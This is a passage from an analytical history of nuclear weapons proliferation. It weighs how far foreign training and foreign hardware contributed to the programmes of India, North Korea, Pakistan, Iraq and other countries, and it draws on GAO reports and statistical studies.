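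The reprocessing plant at Trombay was much more an Indian achievement. In 1958 India decided to build it, and Ramanna gave civilian reasons: reprocessing would recover plutonium for future breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, and would avoid throwing plutonium away as waste. The plant began extracting plutonium in 1964, according to *India Nuclear Milestones*, a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology. Iyengar gives 1965. By 1966 India had kilograms of plutonium.

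Indian engineers designed and built the plant, but other countries had published much of the chemistry. Officials at Oak Ridge told GAO that the United States had disclosed its reprocessing methods in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission also held an international symposium in 1959 on how to process used reactor fuel. Indian chemists could read the published papers without having been to the United States.

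Much of this openness began at the Geneva conference of 1955. Ramanna remembered the papers arriving "in almost a flood, a torrent of literature". He could use them because he was already doing similar research. He had his own paper at the conference, on measurements of beryllium oxide, a possible reactor material. His group had to develop new techniques to make these measurements.

Bhabha was president of the Geneva conference, and Iyengar says that this gave him influence with the heads of foreign laboratories, who then accepted Indians for training. Ramanna remembered scientists from all over the world starting "to say hello to one another". The conference affected India through both its papers and the training places that followed, and nobody can measure the two effects separately.

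Bhabha seems to have thought that fissile material was the main obstacle to building a bomb. He warned the conference that nuclear power would give many countries this material, and that making bombs from it would then be "a relatively easy step". He later said that India could build a bomb in 18 months, a claim Iyengar dates to 1965 in one chapter and 1966 in another. The estimate was probably optimistic. India did not test a device for another eight years or so, mainly because its leaders had not decided to, but it also did much of the preparatory work in that time. Purnima, for example, started up more than six years after Bhabha's death in January 1966.

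### How much the American training mattered

If American training had been essential, we would expect some of the people who led the test to have received it. GAO named senior foreign officials who had trained at Argonne, such as the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and the head of South Africa's uranium enrichment corporation, but no Indians. The omission proves little by itself because the list only gives examples, but it is consistent with what is known about the training of Sethna, Ramanna, Iyengar and Chidambaram.

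The courses also match the plants less closely than it first appears. Argonne's institute taught pyrometallurgical and volatility methods of reprocessing. The plant at Trombay used a third method, which dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium with a solvent. The institute opened two years after India decided to build the plant, so some of its students may have come home in time to help run it, but few can have influenced its basic design. The 15 Indians who attended the earlier Argonne school are more likely to have done so.

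These are good reasons to doubt that the courses were decisive. They do not show that American training as a whole was unimportant, because most of the Indians who trained there learned by doing research, and people below the leaders did most of the work at Trombay. A plutonium plant needs chemists who can analyse samples, engineers who can repair equipment too radioactive to touch, and people who can keep the staff safe. Histories rarely name these workers or the technicians in the Chinese plants.

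The argument that the knowledge was already public is weaker for research than for lectures. University teachers told GAO that their courses covered the principles of reprocessing and enrichment but not the practical techniques. One said that students similarly learn about petroleum refining without learning how to run a refinery. Someone who spent a year in a laboratory could have learned the practical techniques.

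Opinions about the value of that year seem to have depended on what was at stake. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission called training the most important product of its laboratories after research. When GAO asked about weapons a decade later, laboratory officials said that most foreign researchers arrived with all the theory they needed, and that laboratory experience added little to it. The officials may have been right about theory but overlooked the practical experience that a well-educated visitor would lack.

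There is no list of which of the 1,367 went on to work at Trombay or on the device, so the effect of their American research experience is unknown. It seems most likely that this experience helped India build up its civilian laboratories faster, and that those laboratories then made the bomb possible. Training in Canada probably mattered more per person, because the operators trained there went home to run a closely related reactor. But India had several countries to learn from, so losing any one would probably have delayed the programme without ending it.

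### The training school at Trombay

Foreign laboratories could not supply enough people for Bhabha's plans, and he did not want to take senior staff from India's few good universities. He decided to recruit new graduates and teach them himself. Grover, Tiwari and Vasudeva Rao (2022), in *From the Atomic Energy Training School to the Homi Bhabha National Institute*, describe the school he opened for this purpose. Its one-year course began on 17 August 1957 with 141 trainees: 54 in physics, 38 in chemistry, 23 in chemical engineering, 16 in mechanical engineering and 10 in electrical engineering. The school added metallurgy the following year.

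The mix of subjects resembles the one GAO later listed as relevant to weapons, although any large nuclear power programme needs it too. The first teachers were senior scientists from Trombay and the Tata Institute, with some experts from other local institutions. People who had studied in Cambridge, London or Chalk River could therefore teach what they knew to a whole class each year.

Bhabha gave figures for one year's intake in a lecture in January 1966. About 3,400 graduates applied, and committees selected 251 by interview. Of these, 130 joined the school, and 125 completed the course and got jobs. They then worked in small research groups, and Bhabha said they became very useful after two or three years. He admitted the system put a heavy load on the senior staff.

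The years in a research group were probably as important as the course. Grover and his co-authors argue that the school passes on tacit as well as explicit knowledge, and that teaching helps preserve the tacit part. They have an interest in saying so, since all three worked for the institute that grew out of the school. But the arrangement meets the conditions that MacKenzie and Spinardi set for keeping a skill alive, because newcomers learned from experienced people and then had real work to do.

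The school produced 110 to 140 graduates a year, which would have made around 2,000 by the 1974 test. That is more than all the Indians who did research in American atomic laboratories up to 1977, and nearly all the school's graduates would have gone straight into the Indian programme. The two groups overlap because Bhabha sent some of the graduates abroad for further experience. Iyengar thought they adapted quickly because they had been well prepared at home.

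Foreign training was therefore most valuable early on, when it helped produce the first teachers. A country that wanted to limit India's expertise would have had to act before 1957 or soon after. By the late 1970s, when applicants from India needed special approval to do research in American laboratories, Trombay had been training its own staff for two decades.

### From the 1974 test to the 1998 tests

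India did not test again for 24 years, until May 1998, when it announced five explosions in three days. By then, many of the people who had prepared the first device had retired. The gap was shorter than the two generations after which MacKenzie and Spinardi expected weapons skills to disappear, but longer than the United States took to lose the ability to make Fogbank.

The Wilson Center's *India's Department of Atomic Energy* credits the 1974 and 1998 tests to the department's institutions and scientists. Chidambaram, who had worked on the 1974 device, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in 1998. Anil Kakodkar, a graduate of the training school who had also worked on the first test, was by then director of the Trombay centre. The school had taken in new trainees every year between the tests, and almost all the programme's leaders since about 2000 have been its graduates.

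The training school supplied people, but continuing weapons and reactor work kept their skills in use. India started a larger plutonium reactor, Dhruva, in 1985. The Wisconsin Project cites a report, attributed to Indian officials, that Trombay and its parent department had made about 25 plutonium bomb cores since the mid-1970s. If this is correct, the staff had been doing the hardest manufacturing work throughout the supposed gap.

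Home-grown expertise also helped India cope when foreign suppliers withdrew after 1974. France had helped build a fast reactor at Kalpakkam but refused to provide the fuel, so scientists at Trombay developed a different plutonium fuel for it. The reactor started up in 1985. Iyengar concludes that foreign sanctions have become irrelevant to India.

That is an exaggeration. The Wisconsin Project reports that between 1982 and 1987 India smuggled in Soviet, Chinese and Norwegian heavy water through a German broker and used it in reactors that made plutonium for weapons. India's engineers had been producing heavy water since 1962, so they knew how to make it, but evidently they could not make enough. Ramanna also conceded that the restrictions had delayed many reactors, though he denied that they had really hampered the programme.

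The 1998 tests suggest that India had retained its old skills better than it had learned new ones. Nobody seriously doubts that its fission bomb worked. India also claimed to have tested a thermonuclear device, in which a fission explosion sets off a second stage that gets much of its energy from fusion. Analysts at Livermore reportedly concluded that the second stage had failed to ignite as planned.

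Iyengar also had doubts, which he explained with simple arithmetic. India estimated that the two larger explosions together yielded 43 kilotons. If the fission bomb accounted for at least 10, the thermonuclear device produced no more than 33. Its first stage, a fission bomb boosted with a little fusion fuel, could have produced most of that energy by itself, leaving only a few kilotons for the second stage. In 2000 he told a newspaper that perhaps less than 10 per cent of the fusion fuel had burned.

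Iyengar wanted India to resume testing, so the doubts suited his case. The official Indian position remains that the device worked. The estimate of the total energy is uncertain because both devices exploded at the same time and their seismic signals overlapped. Still, a partial failure would not be surprising, because the scientists at Trombay had spent 24 years making plutonium and working on fission devices but had never tested a two-stage weapon, and no foreign course had taught them how to build one.

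## North Korean scientists trained at Dubna

North Korea helped found JINR, the joint institute at Dubna, in 1956 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The fifty-year gap, much longer than in China or India, makes it hard to tell what the early training contributed. North Korea's archives are also closed, so most evidence comes from Russian officials and documents, South Korean researchers and a few defectors.

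### From Dubna to Yongbyon

North Korea started with very few physicists. Robert Collins's *Slaves to the Bomb* (2024), a report for an American human rights group, lists 80 scientists and engineers who went north after Japanese rule ended in 1945. Eleven were physicists, all from universities in Japan or colonial Korea. In June 1956 the heads of the North Korean Academy of Sciences told the Soviet ambassador that they had no trained staff, literature or fissionable material for nuclear physics.

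Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang introduced a nuclear physics course in 1955, and in March 1956 North Korea signed an agreement on nuclear research with the Soviet Union. Robert Collins writes that 30 scientists then went to Dubna to study subjects such as high-energy physics and radiochemistry. The university began sending students to Dubna in the late 1950s, according to *Kim Il Sung University*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense treats the 1956 agreement and the training at Dubna as the foundation of the North's nuclear expertise.

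In September 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to help build a nuclear research centre in North Korea. North Korea placed it at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometres from Pyongyang, and code-named it the "Furniture Factory". NTI's *Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center* dates the construction to 1961–1964, but Soviet engineers' reports suggest slower progress. At the end of April 1963 the builders had not started the reactor building's foundations, and a shortage of drilling rigs forced geologists to dig a well by hand. The Soviet-supplied reactor, a small research model called the IRT-2000, started up in 1965.

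North Koreans also trained at Yongbyon, where Vladislav Kotlov led a team of 40 Soviet specialists from 1963 to 1965. The Moscow Times' *Russia*, an article from about 1994, reports that his team trained North Koreans on the site while others went to the Soviet Union to study. A North Korean could therefore have learned to run a reactor from Soviet engineers without going to Dubna. Kotlov thought North Korean specialists had reached the same level as Russian ones, but he had left Yongbyon almost thirty years earlier and was partly judging his own pupils.

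### How many North Koreans trained in the Soviet Union

The published estimates disagree, partly because they count different groups. Aleksei Sissakian, then the director of JINR, gave Greenlees the lowest figure for Dubna in an interview for *North Korea's half century quest for nukes*, a newspaper report from around the time of the first test. Robert Collins gives a much higher figure for Dubna, citing Alexander Zhebin's history of Soviet–North Korean nuclear cooperation, and cites the political scientist Walter Clemens for all Soviet institutes together. *Assessing North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Capability* (2015), by Lee Chun-keun of the Science and Technology Policy Institute in South Korea, gives an estimate for everyone who had spent time abroad.

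| Estimate | Whom it covers | Who gives it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | First group at Dubna after March 1956 | Robert Collins | No separate source |
| About 100 | Everyone at Dubna from 1956 to about 2006 | Sissakian | Statement by JINR's director |
| About 250 | Students sent to Dubna | Robert Collins | Zhebin's history |
| 250 to over 300 | People who completed courses at any Soviet institute | Robert Collins | Clemens, who used newly opened archives |
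| 250–300 | Highly trained staff with time in any foreign country | Lee | His own estimate, with no method given |

Sissakian was in the best position to know how many North Koreans had been at Dubna, although he gave a round number and had some reason to play down his institute's part in a weapons programme. He also said that five to eight attended each year, which would add up to 250 to 400 annual places over fifty years. If about 100 people filled those places, each stayed two and a half to four years on average, which is plausible for a research post. Someone who added up the annual lists could therefore count the same 100 people as 250 or more. This is only a guess, because the rate may have been different in earlier decades.

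Lee's figure probably describes a different group. Someone who went to Dubna at 20 in 1956 would have been 79 when Lee published, so few of the first trainees were probably still working. Either many people went abroad later, or his estimate is an old total not adjusted for retirements. The South Korean defence ministry describes the training but gives no number, and the defector Ko Yong Hwan, a source for the university's history, gives a date but no number. The evidence supports roughly 100 to 250 trainees for Dubna and perhaps 300 for the whole Soviet Union.

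Of the 250 people in Zhebin's count, only 25 defended theses and two received doctorates. The 25 presumably earned the Soviet candidate's degree, which is close to a Western doctorate, and the two presumably earned the higher Soviet doctorate. Many of the others may have been visiting researchers who never intended to take a degree. Sissakian did not credit North Koreans with any ground-breaking work, although one, Kim Hi-in, received a JINR prize in 1961 for the antiparticle that Wang Ganchang's group had discovered.

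North Korea's membership in JINR ended on 21 November 2015, according to the institute's own page on the country, which Robert Collins consulted in December 2020. Collins attributes this to international sanctions. NTI's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR)* still lists North Korea as a member, but NTI has stopped updating that page.

### Do Sang Rok and Choi Hak Geun

Do Sang Rok, who did the most to establish nuclear physics in North Korea, trained in Japan rather than the Soviet Union. He earned a physics degree at Tokyo Imperial University in 1930 and later taught in Manchuria. After the war he became a dean at the main university in Seoul, but lost the post in June 1946. Robert Collins attributes this to his part in a left-wing protest, while other accounts mention an allegation of embezzlement. He went north, met Kim Il Sung on 3 July and set up the physics and mathematics department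 at the new Kim Il Sung University. He ran the department until his death in 1990.

Do had therefore been teaching physics in Pyongyang for about ten years when JINR opened, and he presumably taught some of the students who went there. Like the senior Chinese physicists, he had finished his education before Soviet training was available.

Choi Hak Geun is one of the few named officials known to have been at Dubna. He became minister for the atomic energy industry in 1986. Greenlees reports that the appointment may have been a reward for his diplomatic work rather than for any work in physics. In the 1970s Choi represented North Korea at the IAEA in Vienna, where he found public documents on nuclear energy in the agency's library and sent many of them home. The IAEA did not consider them sensitive.

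Anyone could have copied these documents, but a trained physicist would have been better at judging which were worth sending. This was a modest use of his education, but it may have been valuable to a country that could not easily buy foreign books.

### So Sang Guk and his Soviet contacts

So Sang Guk headed the nuclear physics department at Kim Il Sung University. South Korean press reports from 2009, which NTI cites, describe him as the head of the country's nuclear research and a secret member of its top defence body. Physics Today's *The three men behind North Korea's nuclear program* (2016), a short summary of a Reuters report, adds that he later obtained reactor parts through friends and connections he had made as a student in the Soviet Union.

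This account leaves out where he studied, so he cannot be counted as a Dubna trainee. It also leaves out which parts and which reactor were involved, and whether the Soviet authorities knew about the transfer. He was 77 in January 2016, so he would have been about 18 when JINR opened. He therefore probably studied in the Soviet Union in the late 1950s or the 1960s, and the parts could have been transferred many years later.

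If the story is right, So brought home contacts who could provide help, equipment or introductions. A student can make such contacts without gaining much technical skill, and vice versa. A mediocre physicist who shared a dormitory with a future factory manager might therefore be more useful to a weapons programme than a brilliant one who kept to himself.

Contacts also last differently from skills. A scientist can pass on a skill by teaching it, but So's students would not have inherited his contacts. A contact stops being useful when he or she retires, changes jobs or becomes afraid to help. But contacts don't need constant practice, as technical skills do, and they can supply things the scientist could never have made.

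A supplier worried about contacts would also need different precautions. It can leave sensitive subjects out of a course, but it cannot easily prevent students from making friends, though it can control what those friends can send abroad later. Skill and contacts are still most useful together, because So had to understand reactors well enough to know which parts to ask for and what to do with them.

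### Fifty years from training to test

Much of the long gap was due to government priorities and a lack of money rather than how quickly North Koreans could learn. In the early 1960s the government put power stations and factories ahead of its research reactor. In 1962 its officials asked the Soviet Union to postpone some of the equipment because they were short of foreign currency. For years afterwards, researchers concentrated on industrial uses of radioactive isotopes.

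Nobody outside the country knows when Kim Il Sung decided to build a bomb. Kim Tae Woo, a South Korean nuclear policy specialist whom Greenlees interviewed, says that North Korea wanted one right after the Korean War and asked Moscow for nuclear missiles, but Moscow refused. Other estimates put the decision in the 1960s, the 1970s or even the late 1980s. If one of the later dates is correct, the country spent twenty to thirty-five years on the weapon itself, and the first decades of training were for something else.

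North Korea also lacked plutonium. It separated its first tiny amount around 1975, using the Soviet research reactor. Its own reactor at Yongbyon, with an electrical output of about 5 megawatts, could make enough for weapons but did not start up until 1986. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut this reactor down and left the used fuel in storage, which accounts for nearly a decade of the delay. When the agreement collapsed, it recovered the plutonium in 2003 and tested a device three years later.

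A scientist who was 25 in 1956 would have been 55 when the reactor started up and 75 at the first test. The first trainees could therefore have been senior staff while North Korea was building its plutonium plants, but few can have done the final work on the bomb. Most were older than So, who would have been about 67 at the first test.

The first test also went poorly. Lee reproduces estimates from earthquake measurements that put the explosion at 0.5 to 0.8 kilotons, while North Korea told China that it had reached 4 kilotons. Lee warns that these estimates depend heavily on the rock around the test site. Still, the designers seem to have had trouble with the device, and research in high-energy physics at Dubna would not have prepared anyone to fix it.

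### Teaching a second generation

North Korea replaced its early specialists mainly by teaching new ones at home. Lee estimates that Kim Il Sung University produced about ten nuclear experts a year for twenty years from the 1950s, and 60 a year from 1973. At those rates, the university alone would have produced about 2,200 by the first test, almost nine times the higher estimate for Dubna. Some people belong to both groups, and nobody can check Lee's assumption of steady output, but even with considerable errors the university's total would still be much larger than Dubna's.

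Other sources roughly agree about the scale. NTI gives about 100 nuclear physics graduates a year, who reportedly go to Yongbyon or other nuclear sites nearby. Sources agree less about when the programme began. Ko dates it to 1959, and the South Korean atomic energy institute to 1973. Both could be partly right if the university first taught a small course and later created a larger programme, which would also fit the increase in Lee's figures.

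In the 1980s the government moved much of its applied nuclear research and teaching to Yongbyon. The physics college there eventually offered ten majors in nuclear materials, electronics and reactors. Three were elite majors for gifted students, who entered straight from school without first serving in the army. Another trained reactor technicians in three and a half years. All the students practised in the plants at Yongbyon and spent most of their last term there. The college was so secret that people from other regions did not know it existed.

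As at Trombay, this would have allowed one generation to pass tacit knowledge to the next without anyone going abroad. Students at Yongbyon learned on the equipment they would later operate, which foreign students at Dubna could not do.

Lee writes that in the 1970s the North Korean authorities demoted many professors and researchers for ideological reasons and sent them to labour sites in the provinces. It is not known how many had studied in the Soviet Union, but foreign training would have been wasted on anyone who never returned to the laboratory.

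How much Dubna contributed depends largely on who taught at these institutions. Greenlees writes that many former Dubna trainees held key positions in the programme, but he names only Choi. If dozens of others became teachers, their influence would have reached thousands of students, but it would have been much smaller if most went into administration or unrelated research. No published list of the trainees' later careers shows which happened.

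Dubna probably mattered most at the start. Only 11 physicists had gone north after 1945, so even a first group of 30 trainees made a large difference. Their training in radiochemistry would have been useful for handling used reactor fuel, but the engineering institutes in Moscow probably gave North Koreans more practical preparation for building and running reactors. Histories that mention only Dubna may credit it with what people learned elsewhere.

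### Central direction and Pakistani centrifuges

Some scholars of weapons development offer a different explanation, which they call authoritarian mobilization. They argue that North Korea succeeded because its leaders gave the programme priority for decades and concentrated scientists and heavy industry on it. The leaders built up everything from basic research to manufacturing, and set up organisations to obtain foreign technology legally or illegally. In this view, foreign training was useful only because the country had laboratories and factories where people could apply it. One estimate puts the number of people directly involved in nuclear weapons work at 9,000 to 15,000, far more than ever trained in the Soviet Union.

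The 5-megawatt reactor fits this account well. The South Korean defence ministry writes that North Korea developed it on its own. A North Korean general told an American visitor in 1994 that his country had chosen this type, a British design from the 1950s, partly because all its important features were public. It used natural uranium and graphite, both of which North Korea had. Robert Collins, however, writes that the Soviet Union gave substantial help with it. The choice of a British design counts against his claim, but So's reactor parts might explain some of the disagreement, since parts from personal contacts could have reached Yongbyon without official Soviet aid.

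There are reasons to be cautious about authoritarian mobilization as an explanation. The leadership's lack of interest in its research reactor in the early 1960s does not look like steady early commitment. India, a democracy, also combined foreign training with a large home-grown programme, so the investment in people and plants explains more than the type of government. The theory is also compatible with the view that training abroad mattered, because somebody had to teach the first classes and design the first laboratories.

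North Korea acquired enrichment technology by another route. In the 1990s Jon Pyong Ho, the official who ran the missile programme, arranged to get it from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Lee reports that Pakistan supplied about 20 early P-1 centrifuges and drawings of the more advanced P-2, and gave the North Koreans a tour of its facilities. Many experts still doubted that North Korea could make the special steel for the rotors, but in November 2010 it showed Hecker a plant with 2,000 centrifuges.

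The first test used plutonium from the reactor at Yongbyon, so Pakistani centrifuge technology cannot explain it. The technology gave North Korea a second source of fissile material through enrichment, a field that JINR did not teach. But the engineers who received the machines already had some experience. According to Lee, state plans had included enrichment research since the late 1980s, and a joint project with China on a high-speed centrifuge for biology had ended after an explosion in the laboratory. The Pakistani machines would have been most valuable to people who already knew what could go wrong and needed a working example to copy.

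## Whether trained people mattered more than hardware

In China, India and North Korea, foreign equipment usually came with training or went to people who already had some, so it is hard to say whether the equipment or the training mattered more. The answer also depends on whether "mattered" means that the programme would have failed without the help, that the help brought the first bomb forward, or that the country could not replace the help once the supplier left.

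### Necessity, time and replacement

Necessity alone does not show whether trained people or hardware mattered more, because every programme needs both the plants and people who know how to run them. Dennis lists some of the requirements: fissile material, physicists, chemists, processing plants, computing power, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. It is more useful to ask whether a country had to get its people or its hardware from abroad.

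The time that foreign help saves depends on which task takes longest. Suppose a country needs nine years to make enough fissile material and three years to design a bomb, and works on both at once. It will have a bomb after nine years. Training that shortens the design work to two years saves no time at all, but a foreign reactor that shortens the production of material to seven years saves two. If M is the time for the material and D the time for the design, the total time is

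T = max(M, D).

If a country can design a weapon while it produces the fissile material, and production takes longer, a course in weapons design could teach people a great deal and still do little to bring the first test forward. Training in reactor engineering or chemistry could save more time because it helps produce the material. This account is too simple, since designers need to know something about the material and governments often delay one task or the other.

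After a supplier leaves, the people it trained can teach others, but the plants it supplied still need fuel, spare parts and sometimes heavy water. Hardware can therefore be decisive for a country's first bomb and still make the country more dependent on its supplier than training does.

### China, India and North Korea compared

The table compares the three countries on each of these points. Several entries are judgements, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the help.

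| Question | China | India | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it need foreign training? | Probably, but most of its leading physicists had trained in the West before Soviet help began | Probably for its first teachers, but not the American courses in particular | Probably at the start, when it had very few physicists |
| Did it need foreign hardware? | Yes for a test in 1964, perhaps not for a later one | Yes for a test in 1974, because a Canadian-supplied reactor made most of the plutonium | Disputed; it seems to have built its plutonium reactor largely by itself |
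| How much time did training save? | Unknown | Unknown, but probably more in the 1950s than later | Unknown |
| How much time did hardware save? | Probably several years | Probably several years | Probably little before the first test |
| What happened when the help ended? | Nine industrial projects shut down, but Chinese staff finished others and designed the bomb | India trained its own staff but had to smuggle in heavy water | Its universities trained successors, and Pakistan supplied centrifuges |

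Hardware seems to have affected the date of the first test in China and India more than training did. Without the foreign hardware, both countries would have needed another source of fissile material, which would have taken years to build. It is much harder to estimate how long either would have taken to train its staff without foreign teachers. The comparison somewhat understates the importance of training, because a reactor cannot run without trained operators, and foreigners had taught some of the people who ran these plants.

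Trained people mattered more than hardware once the suppliers had left. China lost equipment and blueprints in 1960, and India lost fuel and other supplies after 1974, but a lack of skilled staff did not stop either programme. Both countries had already trained many people by then, so their experience does not show that a programme would survive if its supplier left after a year or two.

North Korea fits this pattern less well because it largely built its most important reactor itself. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reports that American intelligence first noticed the reactor in 1982, two years after construction began. The United States did not realise until 1984 that it was large enough to be well suited to making plutonium, and North Korea did not formally tell the IAEA about it until 1992. Although a supplier can keep some control over a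 reactor it builds, it may not know that its former students are building one.

By 1992, IAEA analysts thought North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. If they were right, a shortage of material cannot fully explain why the country waited until 2006 to test one. The government may have had political reasons to wait, or the designers may not have been ready. The poor result of the first test gives some support to the second explanation.

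### Countries that sent students and built no bomb

China, India and North Korea all built bombs, so comparing them cannot show how often training leads to a bomb. The attendance list of the Argonne institute, which taught advanced courses from 1960 to 1965, includes countries that never tried to build one. The table combines GAO's numbers with the list of weapons programmes that the political scientist Christopher Way compiled and Miller uses. Way counts a country as pursuing weapons if it took an important step towards them, such as a cabinet decision.

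| What the country did | Foreign students at the institute | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Built its first weapon later | India 50, South Africa 10, Israel 5, Pakistan 3 | 68 |
| Pursued weapons but did not build them | Brazil 21, Taiwan 7, South Korea 4, Argentina 3, Iran 3, Egypt 2 | 40 |
| Did not pursue weapons | Japan 75, Yugoslavia 15, sixteen other countries 55 | 145 |
| Tested its first weapon in the month the institute opened | France 3 | 3 |
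| All countries | | 256 |

Training at Argonne was not enough to make a country build a bomb. About 27 per cent of the students came from countries that later built one, and 57 per cent came from countries that did not pursue one. Japan sent more students than India, South Africa, Israel and Pakistan combined. It had a nuclear power programme and faced what Miller considers a threatening environment, but it did not pursue weapons.

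The number of students a country sent is also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. If the earlier Argonne school and the Oak Ridge course are included, Italy sent 55 people, Pakistan 36, Taiwan 27, Israel 18 and South Africa 16. The senior officials whom GAO named as former Argonne students came from Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Of these seven countries, only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build weapons.

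Every country outside the communist world that built its first bomb after 1960 had sent students to the institute. This pattern is consistent with foreign training being necessary, but it could also have appeared if the courses had been useless for weapons work, because the institute attracted students from most countries with a serious interest in nuclear science.

University enrolments were more closely connected with an interest in weapons. At three American universities that GAO visited in the late 1970s, the largest groups among the 145 foreign graduate students on nuclear courses came from Iran, Taiwan and Brazil. Way counts all three countries as having pursued weapons at some point, but none had built one by 2017, when Miller published his study.

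Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan had trained people but had trouble getting the most sensitive equipment. In the 1970s the United States opposed other suppliers' plans to sell them enrichment or reprocessing technology. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in each case in stopping the exports or tightening the safeguards. This suggests that controlling hardware can hold back a country that already has trained people. But American pressure could also change whether a government still wanted a bomb, so these cases don't isolate the effect of controlling hardware.

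A similar correction applies to hardware. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated around 1979 that about 40 countries would have enough material for at least a few bombs by 1985, but only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. Much of this material was presumably plutonium in used reactor fuel. A country would still have to separate the plutonium, and many of these countries had no wish to do so.

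Attendance figures for nuclear courses also leave out most of the people a weapons programme employs. Only 6.5 per cent of the people in GAO's survey of the American weapons laboratories were nuclear specialists. The same laboratories employed 138 chemists and chemical engineers, 90 people trained in electrical engineering or electronics, and 62 mathematicians and statisticians. Even a new programme, which would need a larger share of nuclear specialists, could train much of its staff in ordinary university departments.

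These figures support GAO's conclusion that nobody could accurately estimate how much American training had contributed. A count of students does not show what they did after they went home or whether their government wanted a bomb.

### Equipment without people, and people without equipment

Libya is the usual example of a country that bought equipment without the staff to use it. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who later supplied North Korea, apparently promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, including the means to machine uranium or plutonium. Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have operated it. The country had already bought sophisticated conventional weapons that nobody in its armed forces could use. He thinks Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a bomb.

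This is plausible, but nobody found out whether he was right, because the complete system never seems to have arrived and Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Its engineers might have learned to use the equipment given another ten or fifteen years. The case does show that a country can buy machines much faster than it can build up a staff to run them.

Pakistan had Khan himself, who had worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of URENCO, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. He took home drawings of URENCO's centrifuges and lists of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan could then order many of the parts from companies that already knew how to make them.

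Khan, whose career is often used to show how much a single trained person can do, brought back drawings and lists as well as the knowledge in his head. These documents were explicit knowledge, which a spy without technical training could have copied, though Khan's training would have helped him choose what to take and understand it afterwards. He also depended on foreign companies being willing to sell. Pakistan's weapons programme had begun by January 1972, before he came back, so he did not create the country's interest in the bomb.

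China reportedly gave Pakistan even more direct help in 1982, when it provided the blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks this did very little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because Pakistan still had to learn the practical skills. If the reports are correct, Pakistan already had the fissile material for its first two weapons, and any remaining delay would reflect the time it took to learthose skills. But Dennis relies on news reports and gives no date by which Pakistan had a usable weapon, so he cannot show that the delay was long.

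Iraq shows how skilled people can sometimes make up for missing equipment. In 1983, two years after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq. It thought Iraq's chances of being able to make a weapon by the 1990s depended critically on another country supplying a large reactor soon. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment instead and kept most of the work hidden. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991.

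Some of Iraq's machines were calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. Ernest Lawrence had built calutrons for the Manhattan Project, and by the 1980s other countries considered them obsolete. According to Dennis, intelligence agencies had expected Iraq to start with more modern methods. Calutrons gave Iraq's engineers a substitute for hardware they could not get, but the machines were slow. The American ones, even together with other enrichment plants, had produced enough uranium for only one bomb after a year. Dennis doubts that Iraq could ever have built many weapons this way.

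Dennis concludes from the IAEA's November 2011 report on Iran's programme, and from later commentary, that Iran had brought in Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Iran seems to have hired Danilenko to fill a particular gap, and he reportedly taught Iranians how to make the specialised electronics for fast-acting detonators. The American-backed programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists appear to have missed him.

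Dennis accepts that Iran might have developed the detonators without Danilenko. The Iranian government clearly thought foreign experience was worth paying for, but that does not show how much time the experience saved. A specialist like Danilenko could be very useful to a team that had already done most of the work, but almost useless otherwise. Even with his help, Iran would have needed a test to be sure that its design worked.

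### What the statistical studies found

Individual cases can support almost any view of foreign help, so several political scientists have compared many countries. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. He counts training scientists among the kinds of help that raise the risk, and concludes that no kind is "proliferation-proof".

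This is the most direct statistical support for the view that training matters. But many agreements cover both training and equipment, so their effects are difficult to separate. A signed agreement also does not mean that the help arrived. Miller points out that more than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but did not start building a power reactor in the period the data cover.

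Other researchers have studied narrower kinds of help. Matthew Kroenig studied sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines as the transfer of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied IAEA technical aid related to producing and processing nuclear fuel. According to Miller's summary, both are associated with a higher chance that a country will pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

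If sensitive help is the main danger, most foreign trainees contributed little to it. About 13,500 foreigners from outside the Soviet bloc did research in American atomic laboratories between 1955 and early 1977. GAO found only 17 at Argonne who had worked on reprocessing or enrichment, and at least nine at Brookhaven who had worked on recycling plutonium. Oak Ridge listed 44 who had worked on the plutonium fuel cycle or might have seen documents about it. The IAEA also arranged 65 fellowships in reprocessing between 1958 and 1976. Still, even one or two people with the right experience could be important to a country that had nobody else.

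Miller studied nuclear power and reached a different result. He counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. Between 1954 and 2000, such countries started a weapons programme in 0.51 per cent of the years observed, compared with 0.20 per cent for countries without an energy programme. If only operating reactors count, the rate is lower for countries with one (0.17 per cent) than for those without (0.25 per cent).

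These percentages are based on very few events. The 0.51 per cent works out to four weapons programmes and the 0.20 per cent to eleven. A statistical test gives a 10 per cent probability that a gap at least this large would appear by chance if energy programmes made no difference. One of the four programmes was Iran's, which began while work on the country's power reactor had stopped. When Miller left Iran out of his simplest statistical model, the evidence for an effect became much weaker.

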